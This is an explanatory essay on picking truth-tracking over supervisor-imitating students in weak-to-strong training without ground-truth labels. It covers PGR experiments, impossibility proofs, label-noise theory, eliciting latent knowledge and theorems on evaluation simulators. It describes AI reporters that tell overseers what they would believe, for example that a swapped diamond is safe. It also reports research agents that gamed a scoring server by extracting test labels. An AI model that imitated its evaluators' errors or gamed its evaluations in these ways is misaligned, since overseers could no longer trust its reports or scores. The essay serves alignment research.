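# Telling truth-tracking students from supervisor-imitating ones without ground-truth labels

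## Truth-tracking and imitating students, and what a selector can observe

Weak-to-strong training trains a capable machine-learning model, the *strong student*, on answers from a less capable *weak supervisor*. The supervisor is a small model in experiments and a human in the case that worries researchers. Its answers are called *weak labels*, and some of them are wrong. The correct answers are called the *ground truth*. Experimenters have them, but nobody does in the case that worries researchers.

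The practice matters because developers today steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, describes a case where it would stop working. If an assistant wrote a million lines of complicated code, no human could reliably judge whether the code followed the user's intentions or was safe to run.

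Suppose people label such cases anyway and get a fraction of them wrong. A strong student may learn the task the labellers had in mind and answer correctly even where they err, which makes it a *truth-tracking student*. Or it may learn to predict what the labellers would say, errors included, which makes it an *imitating student*. There is hope for truth-tracking because a model pretrained well enough to write complicated code has presumably already learned something about whether code does what a user asked, so the labels need only draw that knowledge out. The concern is that training scores the student only on matching the labels, which could lead it to imitate the labellers instead. Whoever trains several students must choose one without ground truth.

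### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues wanted to study this problem before superhuman models exist, so they used a small model in place of the human. For the language tasks, they split each dataset in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model (trained it further for the task) on one half with ground truth. The small model's predictions on the other half became the weak labels, which they used to fine-tune a much larger model. They also fine-tuned the large model on ground truth and used its accuracy as a ceiling, a rough measure of the best it can do on the task.

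The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks converted to binary classification, a set of chess puzzles, and predicting which of two replies a person preferred, using the data for ChatGPT's reward model.

To score a student, the paper introduces *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

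$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In one of the paper's side experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy on the test images. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without labels. The student reached 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent, its ceiling, when trained on ground truth. Its PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 41.5 percent. A student built on a smaller version of DINO reached only 60.7 percent with AlexNet's labels but had a PGR of 57.8 percent, because its ceiling was just 63.7. PGR is a fair way to rank students built from the same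 strong model, but it can rank a less accurate student higher when the strong models differ.

All three accuracies in the PGR formula are measured against ground truth. An experimenter who has the labels can therefore compute PGR, but someone who must choose among students without labels cannot.

In nearly every setting they tested, Burns and colleagues found that the student became more accurate than the supervisor whose labels trained it, which they call *weak-to-strong generalization*. On the language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50 percent. On chess, PGR ranged from near zero with the weakest supervisors to above 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align models, it was usually around 10 percent.

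### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

Imitation is one of several possible causes of the shortfall. Burns and colleagues point out that a student may learn to predict how the supervisor would classify each example, especially when the supervisor's errors are systematic and easy to learn. They add that with unlimited training data, fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

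They saw signs of this in the training curves. Overfitting normally means that a model memorises particular examples after several passes over them, but here it began within a single pass (one epoch), before the student had seen any example twice. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy on ground truth often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the epoch, whereas it typically kept rising when the two were close in size. The student cannot have been memorising individual examples late in the epoch, so it was presumably learning the supervisor's pattern of error. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports significant overfitting on mathematical problems and attributes it to how easily strong models fit wrong labels.

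Burns and colleagues tested stopping training when the student's accuracy peaked, using ground truth to find the peak. On reward modelling, this typically raised PGR by around 5 percentage points over the end of training. On the language tasks, it gained 15 points over the end of training and 10 points over stopping where accuracy on held-out *weak* labels was best. They say that stopping on ground truth "does not constitute a valid method", because it uses labels that the problem assumes are unavailable. In the conference version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) call it "oracle (cheating)" early stopping. The gains may also be slightly too high, since the highest of many noisy accuracy measurements tends to overstate the true accuracy. Still, better students did exist partway through those training runs, though the experimenters needed ground truth to find them.

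In theory, the contrast between checkpoints can be even sharper. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a simplified network with abundant training data and proves that, with high probability, an ordinary training run has a stopping time at which the student fits every correctly labelled training example and none of the examples with flipped labels.

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the students were mixtures of the two types, answering correctly on some of the supervisor's errors and copying others. The researchers measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. If a supervisor is right on 80 percent of questions, a student that is always right agrees with it on exactly 80 percent, so any higher agreement must include some shared mistakes. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task. But the students were also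 more accurate than their supervisors, so they cannot have copied every mistake. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did, which surprised the researchers because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it is trained on.

How much a student copies depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues built several artificial sets of weak labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. When they flipped labels at random, the student's accuracy often kept improving throughout training, because random flips have no pattern to learn. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned those of a real weak model. In an extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's label into the prompt, so that copying required no skill. Average PGR under plain fine-tuning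 dropped to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Imitation depends on *learnable errors*, which are mistakes that a student can predict from the input.

### Why there are many students to choose from

A training run produces many possible students, because it saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at successive steps. The early-stopping results show that these can differ a good deal. Each change of learning rate, random seed, number of epochs or method produces another series of checkpoints. Burns and colleagues tried, among other things, keeping only the labels on which the supervisor was most confident, restricting how much of the network could change, averaging weights over training, and asking the student for the same answer when it had rephrased the question. Using ground truth, they found that most of these methods brought little or no consistent gain. They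 acknowledge having checked students against ground truth many times while developing their methods, and as a safeguard they held out their largest model and about half of the language datasets.

This is rarely a problem in ordinary machine learning. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes the usual practice, in which developers compare algorithms, settings and checkpoints on a held-out validation set with correct labels. When only noisy labels exist, the nearest substitute is a validation set with noisy labels. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) measures how much accuracy is lost by this substitution. Most earlier studies of noisy labels reported a model's best test accuracy or its average over the last few epochs, both of which require the test set. The benchmark also reports test accuracy at the epoch where accuracy on the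 *noisy* validation set peaks, which is the accuracy someone without correct labels would get. The 10-point gap on Burns and colleagues' language tasks is the same kind of loss.

The number of candidates has since grown greatly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents try to raise PGR for a small strong model and an even smaller supervisor. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours.

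That is close to a perfect score, but the way the agents chose among their students suggests that the selection problem remains. The agents never held the correct labels, but they could submit unlimited sets of predictions to a remote server that did, and it returned a PGR for each set. Wen and colleagues concede that the test set in effect became a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the student with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing how the PGR changed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up.

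The best method carried over to new data, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. So excellent students can exist among the candidates, at least at this small scale, and a search that can consult ground truth will find them. The experiment did not test whether a person without ground truth could have picked out the 0.97 student.

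### What the selector sees

The *selector* is the person who has to choose among the students. The selector has the inputs and the weak labels, often with the supervisor's probability for each label. The selector can also run every student on any input, including new inputs without weak labels, and record each student's answer and confidence.

Some selection rules need only inputs and outputs. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a rule that finds the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints and prefers the checkpoint that matches it most often. If most checkpoints have learned the supervisor's errors, the most common answers will contain those errors too. Sometimes the selector can also observe the student's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses activations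 to judge which weak labels to trust, in the expectation that this is more reliable than using rules based on outputs.

The selector does not have ground truth or anything that depends on it, such as a student's accuracy or PGR, the training step at which accuracy peaked, or knowledge of which weak labels are wrong. It also cannot use a threshold or stopping rule that someone tuned against correct answers for the same task, because that would be using ground truth indirectly. A *label-free criterion* is a rule that ranks students using only the inputs, the weak labels and the students themselves.

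Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes/no questions, 800 correctly and 200 wrongly. The 200 are the longest questions in the set, so a student can learn the errors from a surface feature. Student T answers all 1,000 correctly. Student S copies every weak label. Student M, which represents the mixtures found in practice, answers the 800 correctly, copies 120 of the supervisor's errors and gets the other 80 long questions right. Assume that a student trained on ground truth would score 100 percent.

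| Student | Correct on the 800 | Correct on the 200 | Accuracy | PGR | Agreement with weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (truth-tracking) | 800 | 200 | 100% | 1.0 | 80% |
| M (mixture) | 800 | 80 | 88% | 0.4 | 92% |
| S (imitating) | 800 | 0 | 80% | 0.0 | 100% |

The selector can fill in only the last of these columns. Ranking the students by agreement with the weak labels puts S first and T last, the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. Burns and colleagues used this rule to decide when to stop training on the language tasks. By subtraction, it gained about 5 points of PGR over training to the end, though a further 10 were achievable.

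Preferring low agreement instead would also fail, because a student that answered by coin flip would agree with the weak labels about half the time and so rank above T. Knowing that the right level of agreement is 80 percent would not help either. A student U could copy the weak labels except on 200 of the shorter questions, where it contradicts a supervisor who was right. U would also agree with 80 percent of the labels, but its accuracy would be 60 percent.

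But the selector sees more than a percentage. The questions on which a student and the supervisor give different answers form that student's *disagreement set*, and the selector can read every question in it. T's set contains the 200 longest questions, U's contains 200 shorter ones, and S's is empty. The next section discusses whether any amount of such reading can settle who is right. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct a related case in which two worlds yield identical unlabelled observations but call for opposite choices.

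## Why unlabelled disagreements do not show who is right

A second case differs from the first only in its answer key. The 1,000 yes/no questions, the four students and everything the selector can observe are the same.

World A is the original case, in which the supervisor is wrong only on the 200 longest questions. In World B, the supervisor is right on all 1,000 questions, so the correct answers to those 200 are the opposite of the correct answers in World A. Student T contradicts the supervisor on exactly those 200 questions, so in World B it gets all of them wrong.

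| Student | Disagrees with the supervisor on | Accuracy in World A | Accuracy in World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | the 200 longest questions | 100% | 80% |
| M | 80 of the longest questions | 88% | 92% |
| S | nothing | 80% | 100% |
| U | 200 shorter questions | 60% | 80% |

T is the best student in World A and S is the best in World B, but the selector has the same material in both worlds. The students are also the same in both, because they trained on the weak labels and never on the key. A label-free criterion uses only this material, so it must return the same student in both worlds, and that student is not the best in at least one of them.

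Randomising does not get around this. A criterion that picks T with probability p in World A also picks T with probability p in World B. It therefore misses the best student with probability 1 − p in World A and at least p in World B, so in one of the two worlds it fails at least half the time. Collecting more questions does not help either, because a million questions with the same pattern would allow the same two answer keys. The better student is *unidentifiable*, meaning that no number of the available observations can determine which student it is, because two different states of the world would produce the same observations.

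When a question has only one possible answer, as a sum does, one of the two keys is false. The argument still applies, because a "world" here means an answer key that the selector cannot rule out. If the selector could work out the answers to the long questions by reading them, or could check a proof supplied by T, it would have ground truth for those questions and the problem would disappear. But the selector cannot settle cases like the million lines of code by reading them.

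The first check on any proposed criterion, before looking at experimental results, should be to write down the answer key on which the supervisor is always right, confirm that the criterion would still return the same student, and ask for a reason to reject that key. The observations fit that key as well as the true one, so the reason has to be a belief held before seeing the data, which is called a *selection assumption*.

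### The share of disagreements a student wins

For yes/no questions, simple arithmetic shows what the selector is missing. Let d be the share of all questions on which student and supervisor disagree, and q the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these questions add nothing to the difference between their accuracies. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Therefore

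$$\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy} = dq - d(1-q) = d(2q-1).$$

Student M disagrees with the supervisor on 80 of the 1,000 questions, so d is 0.08. In World A it wins every disagreement (q = 1) and finishes 8 points above the supervisor. In World B it loses every disagreement (q = 0) and finishes 8 points below. The selector can measure d as precisely as desired but gets no information about q. A large d makes the choice between student and supervisor matter more, but it does not show which is more accurate.

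A student is more accurate than its supervisor exactly when q is above one half. Students usually outperformed their supervisors in the yes/no experiments of Burns and colleagues, so they must usually have been right in most of the disagreements.

The same identity applies to two students. T and M disagree on 120 questions, and T is 12 points more accurate than M in World A and 12 points less accurate in World B. With more than two possible answers, both sides of a disagreement can be wrong, so the accuracy difference between a student and the supervisor becomes d times the difference between the share of disagreements the student gets right and the share the supervisor gets right.

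### If the selector knows the supervisor's accuracy

Suppose the selector has good reason to believe that the supervisor is right on 80 percent of the questions, but does not know which ones. This rules out World B. It also means that S, which copies every label, must score 80 percent.

T and U each disagree with the supervisor on 200 questions. The identity gives each an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2(2q − 1), which can lie anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. In World A, T scores 100 and U scores 60. In another possible world, World C, the supervisor's 200 errors fall on the shorter questions that U disputes, and the scores are reversed. Knowing the supervisor's accuracy therefore does not show which of T and U is more accurate, or whether either is better than S.

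The number of disagreements does rule some students out. The supervisor made only 200 errors, so no student can be right in more than 200 disagreements. A student that disagrees on 500 questions, as a coin-flipper would, can be right on at most the 500 agreements and 200 of the disagreements, which is a score of 70 percent. Any student that disagrees on more than 400 questions must be less accurate than this supervisor, and the selector can reject it without seeing the correct answers. M, which disagrees on 80, must score between 72 and 88 percent.

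Statisticians call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data and assumptions together give bounds instead of a single number. The bounds for different students also depend on each other. Either T or U could score 100 percent, but not both, because the supervisor's 200 errors cannot fall on both sets of questions.

*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) analyses the same problem in medical testing. Researchers usually evaluate a new diagnostic test (the student) against an existing reference test (the supervisor) that also makes mistakes. Such studies measure agreement with the reference, or "apparent" performance. A study that treats agreement as accuracy can never show that the new test is better than the reference.

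One rapid COVID-19 test had a final apparent false negative rate of 15.4 percent, measured against a laboratory PCR test. If PCR detects 90 percent of infected people and never gives a false positive, as Obradović assumes, the true rate is between 20 and 23.9 percent. Of every 100 infected people, PCR detects 90, and the rapid test misses 15.4 percent of those, or about 13.9 people. If the rapid test also misses the 10 people PCR missed, the total is 23.9, which gives the upper figure. The lower figure is close to it because few people tested positive on the rapid test and negative on PCR, so the rapid test can have caught only a few of those 10.

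The bounds here are narrow enough to be useful, and even the lower one is worse than the published rate. For students T and U, the bounds are 40 points apart because these students disagree with the supervisor as often as the supervisor is wrong.

Under the stronger assumption that the new test and the reference make errors independently, given whether the patient is ill, the interval for the new test's performance shrinks to a single number. Obradović says this assumption is generally untenable, for instance when both tests use the same kind of nasal swab. It is even harder to defend for a student that learned from the supervisor's labels.

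Under independence, a student with accuracy a would agree with the supervisor on a share 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) of the 1,000 questions. T and U both agree on 80 percent, which implies an accuracy of 100 percent for both, although U's accuracy in World A is 60 percent. M agrees on 92 percent, which would require an accuracy of 120 percent. The selector can therefore rule out independence for M but not for U, so in World A it gets a precise but badly wrong estimate of U's accuracy.

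### The missing information in Li and Cai's example

In the example so far, every student learned from the same supervisor. Li and Cai prove a similar result for numerical predictions and several supervisors, and work out which facts about the truth are missing.

In their example, each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 predicts 2u + z + v and Supervisor 2 predicts −2u + z − v. The students can use u and z but not v. Each is trained by least squares to match its supervisor and learns only the part of the prediction that depends on u and z, so Student 1 predicts 2u + z and Student 2 predicts −2u + z. The truth is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v.

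If the truth is ½u + v, Student 1 is off by 1.5u + z − v. The flips are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and the mean squared error is 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25. If the truth is −½u − v, Student 1 is off by 2.5u + z + v and its mean squared error is 8.25. Student 2's mean squared error is 8.25 in the first case and 4.25 in the second.

| Mean squared error | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
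|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Average of the two students | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the students are the same in both columns, so a selector could not determine which column applies, even with unlimited unlabelled data or by training more students on any mixture of the two supervisors' labels. It could not even determine whether Student 1 is better or worse than its own supervisor, since Student 1 is worse by 1 in the first column and better by 3 in the second. A student trained on ground truth would have an error of only 1 in either column, so the example does not depend on the students being unfit for the task.

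A selector can average the two students instead of choosing one, as the last row of the table shows. The average has an error of 2.25 whichever truth holds, which is better than either student alone. The best possible weighting, five eighths to the better student and three eighths to the other, would give an error of 2. Not knowing which student is better therefore adds 0.25 to the error, and Li and Cai prove that no label-free way of weighting the students can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

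Their general theorem separates what the selector can compute from what is missing. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two students' predictions, f for the truth, and a bar for an average over inputs. Then

$$\text{error}(s_1) - \text{error}(s_2) = \overline{s_1^2} - \overline{s_2^2} - 2\,\overline{f\,(s_1 - s_2)}.$$

The first two terms on the right involve only the students' predictions, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate them. The last term also involves the truth. In the example, both students have an average square of 5 and they differ by 4u. The average of f times 4u is +2 for one truth and −2 for the other, which makes the difference in error −4 or +4. The choice between the two students therefore depends on one unknown number. For m students, at most m − 1 such numbers are missing. If the students answer yes/no questions, coded as +1 and −1, the missing number carries the same information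 as q in the disagreement identity.

An assumption can therefore settle how each student compares with its supervisor without settling which student is more accurate. Suppose the selector knows that the students can represent the truth exactly, so v plays no part in it. Li and Cai show, without needing correct answers, that each of these least-squares students is then at least as accurate as its supervisor. But the truth could still be ½u or −½u, and changing from one to the other would still swap the two students' errors, which are now 3.25 and 7.25.

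Knowing more about the supervisors may not help either. In a second construction, each supervisor is the best possible predictor given the one feature it uses, and both have a squared error of exactly 5 in both worlds. Even a selector who knows this cannot choose the better student, because the students' errors, about 4.8 and 7.5, swap between the two worlds.

The theory covers only squared error and a single linear learning rule that all the supervisors share. This includes training a final linear layer on a frozen network, but it includes full fine-tuning only through a linear approximation. All the experiments are synthetic, and Li and Cai leave open how often a supervisor's accuracy fails to match its value to a student in practice. The precise count of what is missing may therefore not hold for a fine-tuned language model. The impossibility result still applies, because one can change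 the answer key without changing the labels, whatever kind of model learned from them. Li and Cai describe this part as elementary.

### Earlier proofs of the same limit

Researchers who study how models perform on new kinds of data found the same limit earlier. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider how to estimate a classifier's accuracy in a new setting, given labelled data from another setting and unlabelled data from the new one. They prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only when the available data and assumptions determine the probability of each label given each input in the new setting. Measuring accuracy without labels is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor, which suggests that ranking students is no easier than answering the questions.

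An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice between two classifiers. In the original clinic, half the patients are ill, and coughs occur in 80 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. In a new clinic, 74 percent of patients cough, and nobody knows who is ill. One classifier calls only the coughing patients ill, and the other calls everybody ill.

If the illness has become more common and its symptoms are unchanged (label shift), then 90 percent of the patients must be ill, and the classifier that calls everybody ill is more accurate, with 90 percent against 80 for the one that uses the cough. If coughing has become more common but a cougher's chance of being ill is still 80 percent and a non-cougher's still 20 percent (covariate shift), then only 64.4 percent are ill, and the classifier that uses the cough is more accurate, with 80 percent against 64.4.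 Either assumption, if true, would be enough to pick the right classifier, but we cannot tell from the data which one is true. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with overlapping bell curves and conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift.

Research on learning from mislabelled data, or *label noise*, comes even closer to the selector's problem, because the weak labels are noisy labels. Much of this work assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true answer, not on the particular input. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) makes this assumption and finds that the error rates still cannot be identified without further structure. A supervisor who fails on long questions also violates the assumption, since those errors depend on the input.

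*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example of input-dependent errors in which labellers mark a single input positive 70 percent of the time. The input may be certainly positive, and labellers err 30 percent of the time. Or it may be positive with probability 0.7, and labellers mislabel 10 percent of positives and 23.3 percent of negatives. Both cases produce the same 70 percent, so even a perfect record of what labellers would answer does not show how often they are wrong.

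Liu and colleagues prove that three labels for the same input are necessary and sufficient to recover the error rates, provided that the labels are informative, follow the same pattern of error, and have errors that are independent given the true answer. The result holds only up to swapping the names of the answers, so one must also assume that the labellers are right more often than wrong. The proof does not establish how far several supervisors meet these conditions.

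When each input has only one label, other assumptions can make up for the two missing labels. One is that an input and its two nearest neighbours share the same true answer, so the neighbours' labels can be used as extra labels for that input. Liu and colleagues cite measurements in which more than 99 percent of inputs met this condition when the features used to find neighbours were trained on correct labels. With features trained on noisy labels, the share was around 80 percent, so the assumption was less reliable without correct labels.

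*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that labellers make similar errors on similar inputs. Its method outperformed earlier ones on four synthetic and two real datasets. But this kind of assumption does not distinguish World A from World B, because it is consistent with labellers making errors on all the long questions or on none of them.

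Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the lack of an assumption can cost. Suppose noisy labels are a useful guide except on a share ε of the inputs, and each question has K possible answers. For any learning rule that sees only noisy labels, there is some problem of this kind on which its expected error exceeds the best achievable by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon,$$

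however much data it has. With yes/no questions and ε = 0.2, that is 10 percentage points. A selector who answered the 800 undisputed questions as T and S do, and flipped a coin on the 200 questions where they differ, would lose about 10 points in both World A and World B. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) also finds a lower bound proportional to the noise level, and its authors conclude that learning from noisy samples alone is not possible without additional assumptions.

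Zhu and colleagues also prove that fitting the noisy labels as though they were all correct is nearly optimal in the worst case. With enough data, the excess error of this approach is at most about ε, which is 20 points here, while every method has a worst-case excess error of at least 10 points. A selector who makes no assumptions and plans for the worst case therefore has little reason to look for a truth-tracking student instead of an imitating one.

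### Choosing under an assumption

All these proofs concern selection without assumptions, so they do not rule out selection based on an assumption that happens to be true. If the selector knows that the supervisor fails on long questions, T is the right choice, and the hypothetical World B is no reason to reject it.

The proofs also don't establish how probable each world is. Suppose a selector considers World A 70 percent likely and World B 30 percent likely before seeing the students. Each world, as described, would produce exactly the observations the selector has, so Bayes' rule leaves those probabilities unchanged. T then has an expected accuracy of 94 percent, M of 89.2 percent and S of 86 percent. Choosing T is reasonable, but the choice depends entirely on the initial probabilities, and a selector who began by considering World A 30 percent likely would choose S on the same evidence.

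A selection assumption can also work well over a wide range of cases. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new data. On image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. They say in the same paper that it must fail on some kinds of shift, which follows from their theorem. The benchmark results are consistent with the theorem because it covers every kind of shift, including those the benchmarks don't contain.

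In weak-to-strong training, people usually prefer World A because they believe pretraining has already taught the student the answers. That claim about pretraining may well be true for many tasks, but it could fail on long questions if T has learned a shortcut that breaks down there. The selector would have the same 200 disagreements whether or not the claim is true.

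## When the students agree on every case that can be checked

Students T and S in the earlier example disagree on 200 questions, and the selector can read all of them. The problem is harder when people train students only on questions that humans can answer reliably. Two students may both get all of those questions right and still differ on questions that humans cannot judge.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which developers train a student to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer that happen to be right every time. They then run the student on adversarial code, which contains failures too subtle for the engineer to find. The training could have produced either a truth-tracking student or one that imitates the engineer.

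| Program | Correct answer | Engineer's verdict | Truth-tracking student | Imitating student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | works | works | works | works |
| Obvious flaw | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Hidden flaw | fails | works | fails | works |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of program. On those, the students are equally accurate, agree with the labels equally often, and never contradict the engineer.

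### When running the students exposes the difference

The selector can run both students on unlabelled programs. If some of these have hidden flaws, the students give different answers, and the selector sees a disagreement like the one between T and S. The two-world argument then applies, so the list of disputed programs does not show which student is right.

The selector can also ask the engineer to judge the disputed programs. The student that agrees with the engineer every time is the imitating one, so imitation is fairly easy to recognise once the right inputs are available. Truth-tracking is harder, because a student that disagrees with the engineer may be wrong.

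All this depends on inputs where the students differ. If they disagree on one unlabelled program in 10,000, about 90 percent of random samples of 1,000 programs will contain no disagreement, and the selector would need about 30,000 programs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The important inputs may not exist yet, for instance if a more capable future system will write the code. And two imitating students would agree on everything, so agreement is no evidence that either tracks the truth.

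### The diamond and the camera

The best-known description of this problem has only one student, so there is nothing to compare it with. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. The AI predicts what a camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video still looks fine.

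Christiano and colleagues argue that the part of the AI that makes the predictions must in some sense know about the tampering, since otherwise it could not have predicted the video. They consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on easy scenarios, such as ones where a weak AI runs the building and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that it would also answer correctly in scenarios people cannot judge.

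To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of facts with probabilities for how each depends on others. The predictor's net might record what is at each point in space, while the person's net has a single entry for where the diamond is. One reporter, the *direct translator*, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and fills in the person's entry to match. Another, the *human simulator*, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

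In the training scenarios, people draw the right conclusion from the video, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss (the error that training tries to reduce). Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would find. If people mislabel any of the scenarios, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes.

More cameras would make tampering harder, but the three researchers did not want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every camera. They wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they counted a method as a failure if they found one plausible counterexample, whatever its probability. They showed that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

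*ELK Proposal*, a later post, proposes changing the training so that the human simulator no longer fits equally well. The predictor would have to do a random share of its computation inside a frozen simulation of a person's Bayes net. An accurate description of the room would help the simulated person contribute to the prediction. A predictor that only worked out what the person would say would waste that computing time and predict the video less well.

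The same post reports a counterexample from Evan Hubinger that defeats the scheme. The predictor could pass on what imaginary extra cameras would show. This would help the simulated person about as much as a true description and would produce the right answers in every training scenario, but some plans could fool the imaginary cameras too. The post's author thinks there is a 90 percent chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

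### The two theorems of Friedl and colleagues

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically with *causal influence diagrams*. These diagrams have a circle for each fact about the world, a square for each decision and a diamond for the score that training is meant to raise. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker can see.

In the code example, arrows run from the engineer's verdict and the student's answer to the score, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. When the engineer can observe whether the code works, an arrow also runs from that fact to the verdict. If a flaw is hidden, this arrow is missing and the engineer has to guess. No arrow can run directly from the fact to the score, because developers can't reward what they don't observe.

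The paper calls an answer *truthful* if it matches the fact, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who believes and repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two properties coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer. For such a student, honesty is the same as truth-tracking. An imitating student of this kind has worked out the right answer but gives the engineer's instead.

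The definition of honesty assumes that an AI system has beliefs, which some philosophers dispute. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that inferred beliefs broadly predict a model's outputs better the more capable the model is. This gives the definition some support for highly capable models, which matter most here.

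The first result, Theorem 5.1, is about training data with mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of the training programs have hidden flaws and the engineer approves all of them. As with T and S, the imitating student matches every label and the truth-tracking one falls short, here at 90 percent. Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* if it gets the best possible score under every condition in question. According to the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an *evaluation simulator*, their more general name for a human simulator.

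A mistake is learnable in their sense when the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. An engineer can therefore make many mistakes without making any learnable ones. Suppose the engineer misses 40 percent of the hidden flaws at random. A student that always calls the programs with hidden flaws faulty now matches 96 percent of all the labels, and one that always calls them sound matches 94 percent. The truthful student again scores best, which fits what Burns and colleagues saw when they flipped labels at random.

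Theorem 5.1 applies only to students with the best possible score. Real students often score lower, and the students that Burns and colleagues trained usually became more accurate than their supervisors, even though the labels contained errors the students could have learned. The theorem is better read as a description of what training rewards than as a prediction of what any particular student will do.

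Developers might respond by removing every program that the engineer could get wrong. The truth-tracking and imitating students would then both match every label. By Theorem 5.2, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the simulator (the imitating student).

The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. The same answers are best for both goals throughout training, so an agent that tries to match the evaluator gets a perfect score, then gives a wrong answer on the first program that fools the engineer. Cleaning the labels removes the extra reward for imitation, but it doesn't make training reward truth-tracking more than imitation.

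The theory leaves out some difficulties that could make the real problem worse. It assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the evaluator's picture of the world is accurate. Friedl and colleagues do not propose a solution.

### Is training indifferent?

Theorem 5.2 applies only to "indifferent" training strategies. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. This premise already contains much of the conclusion. The proof adds that a simulator is among the agents with a perfect training score, but does not establish how probable a simulator is. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, which the proof does not establish.

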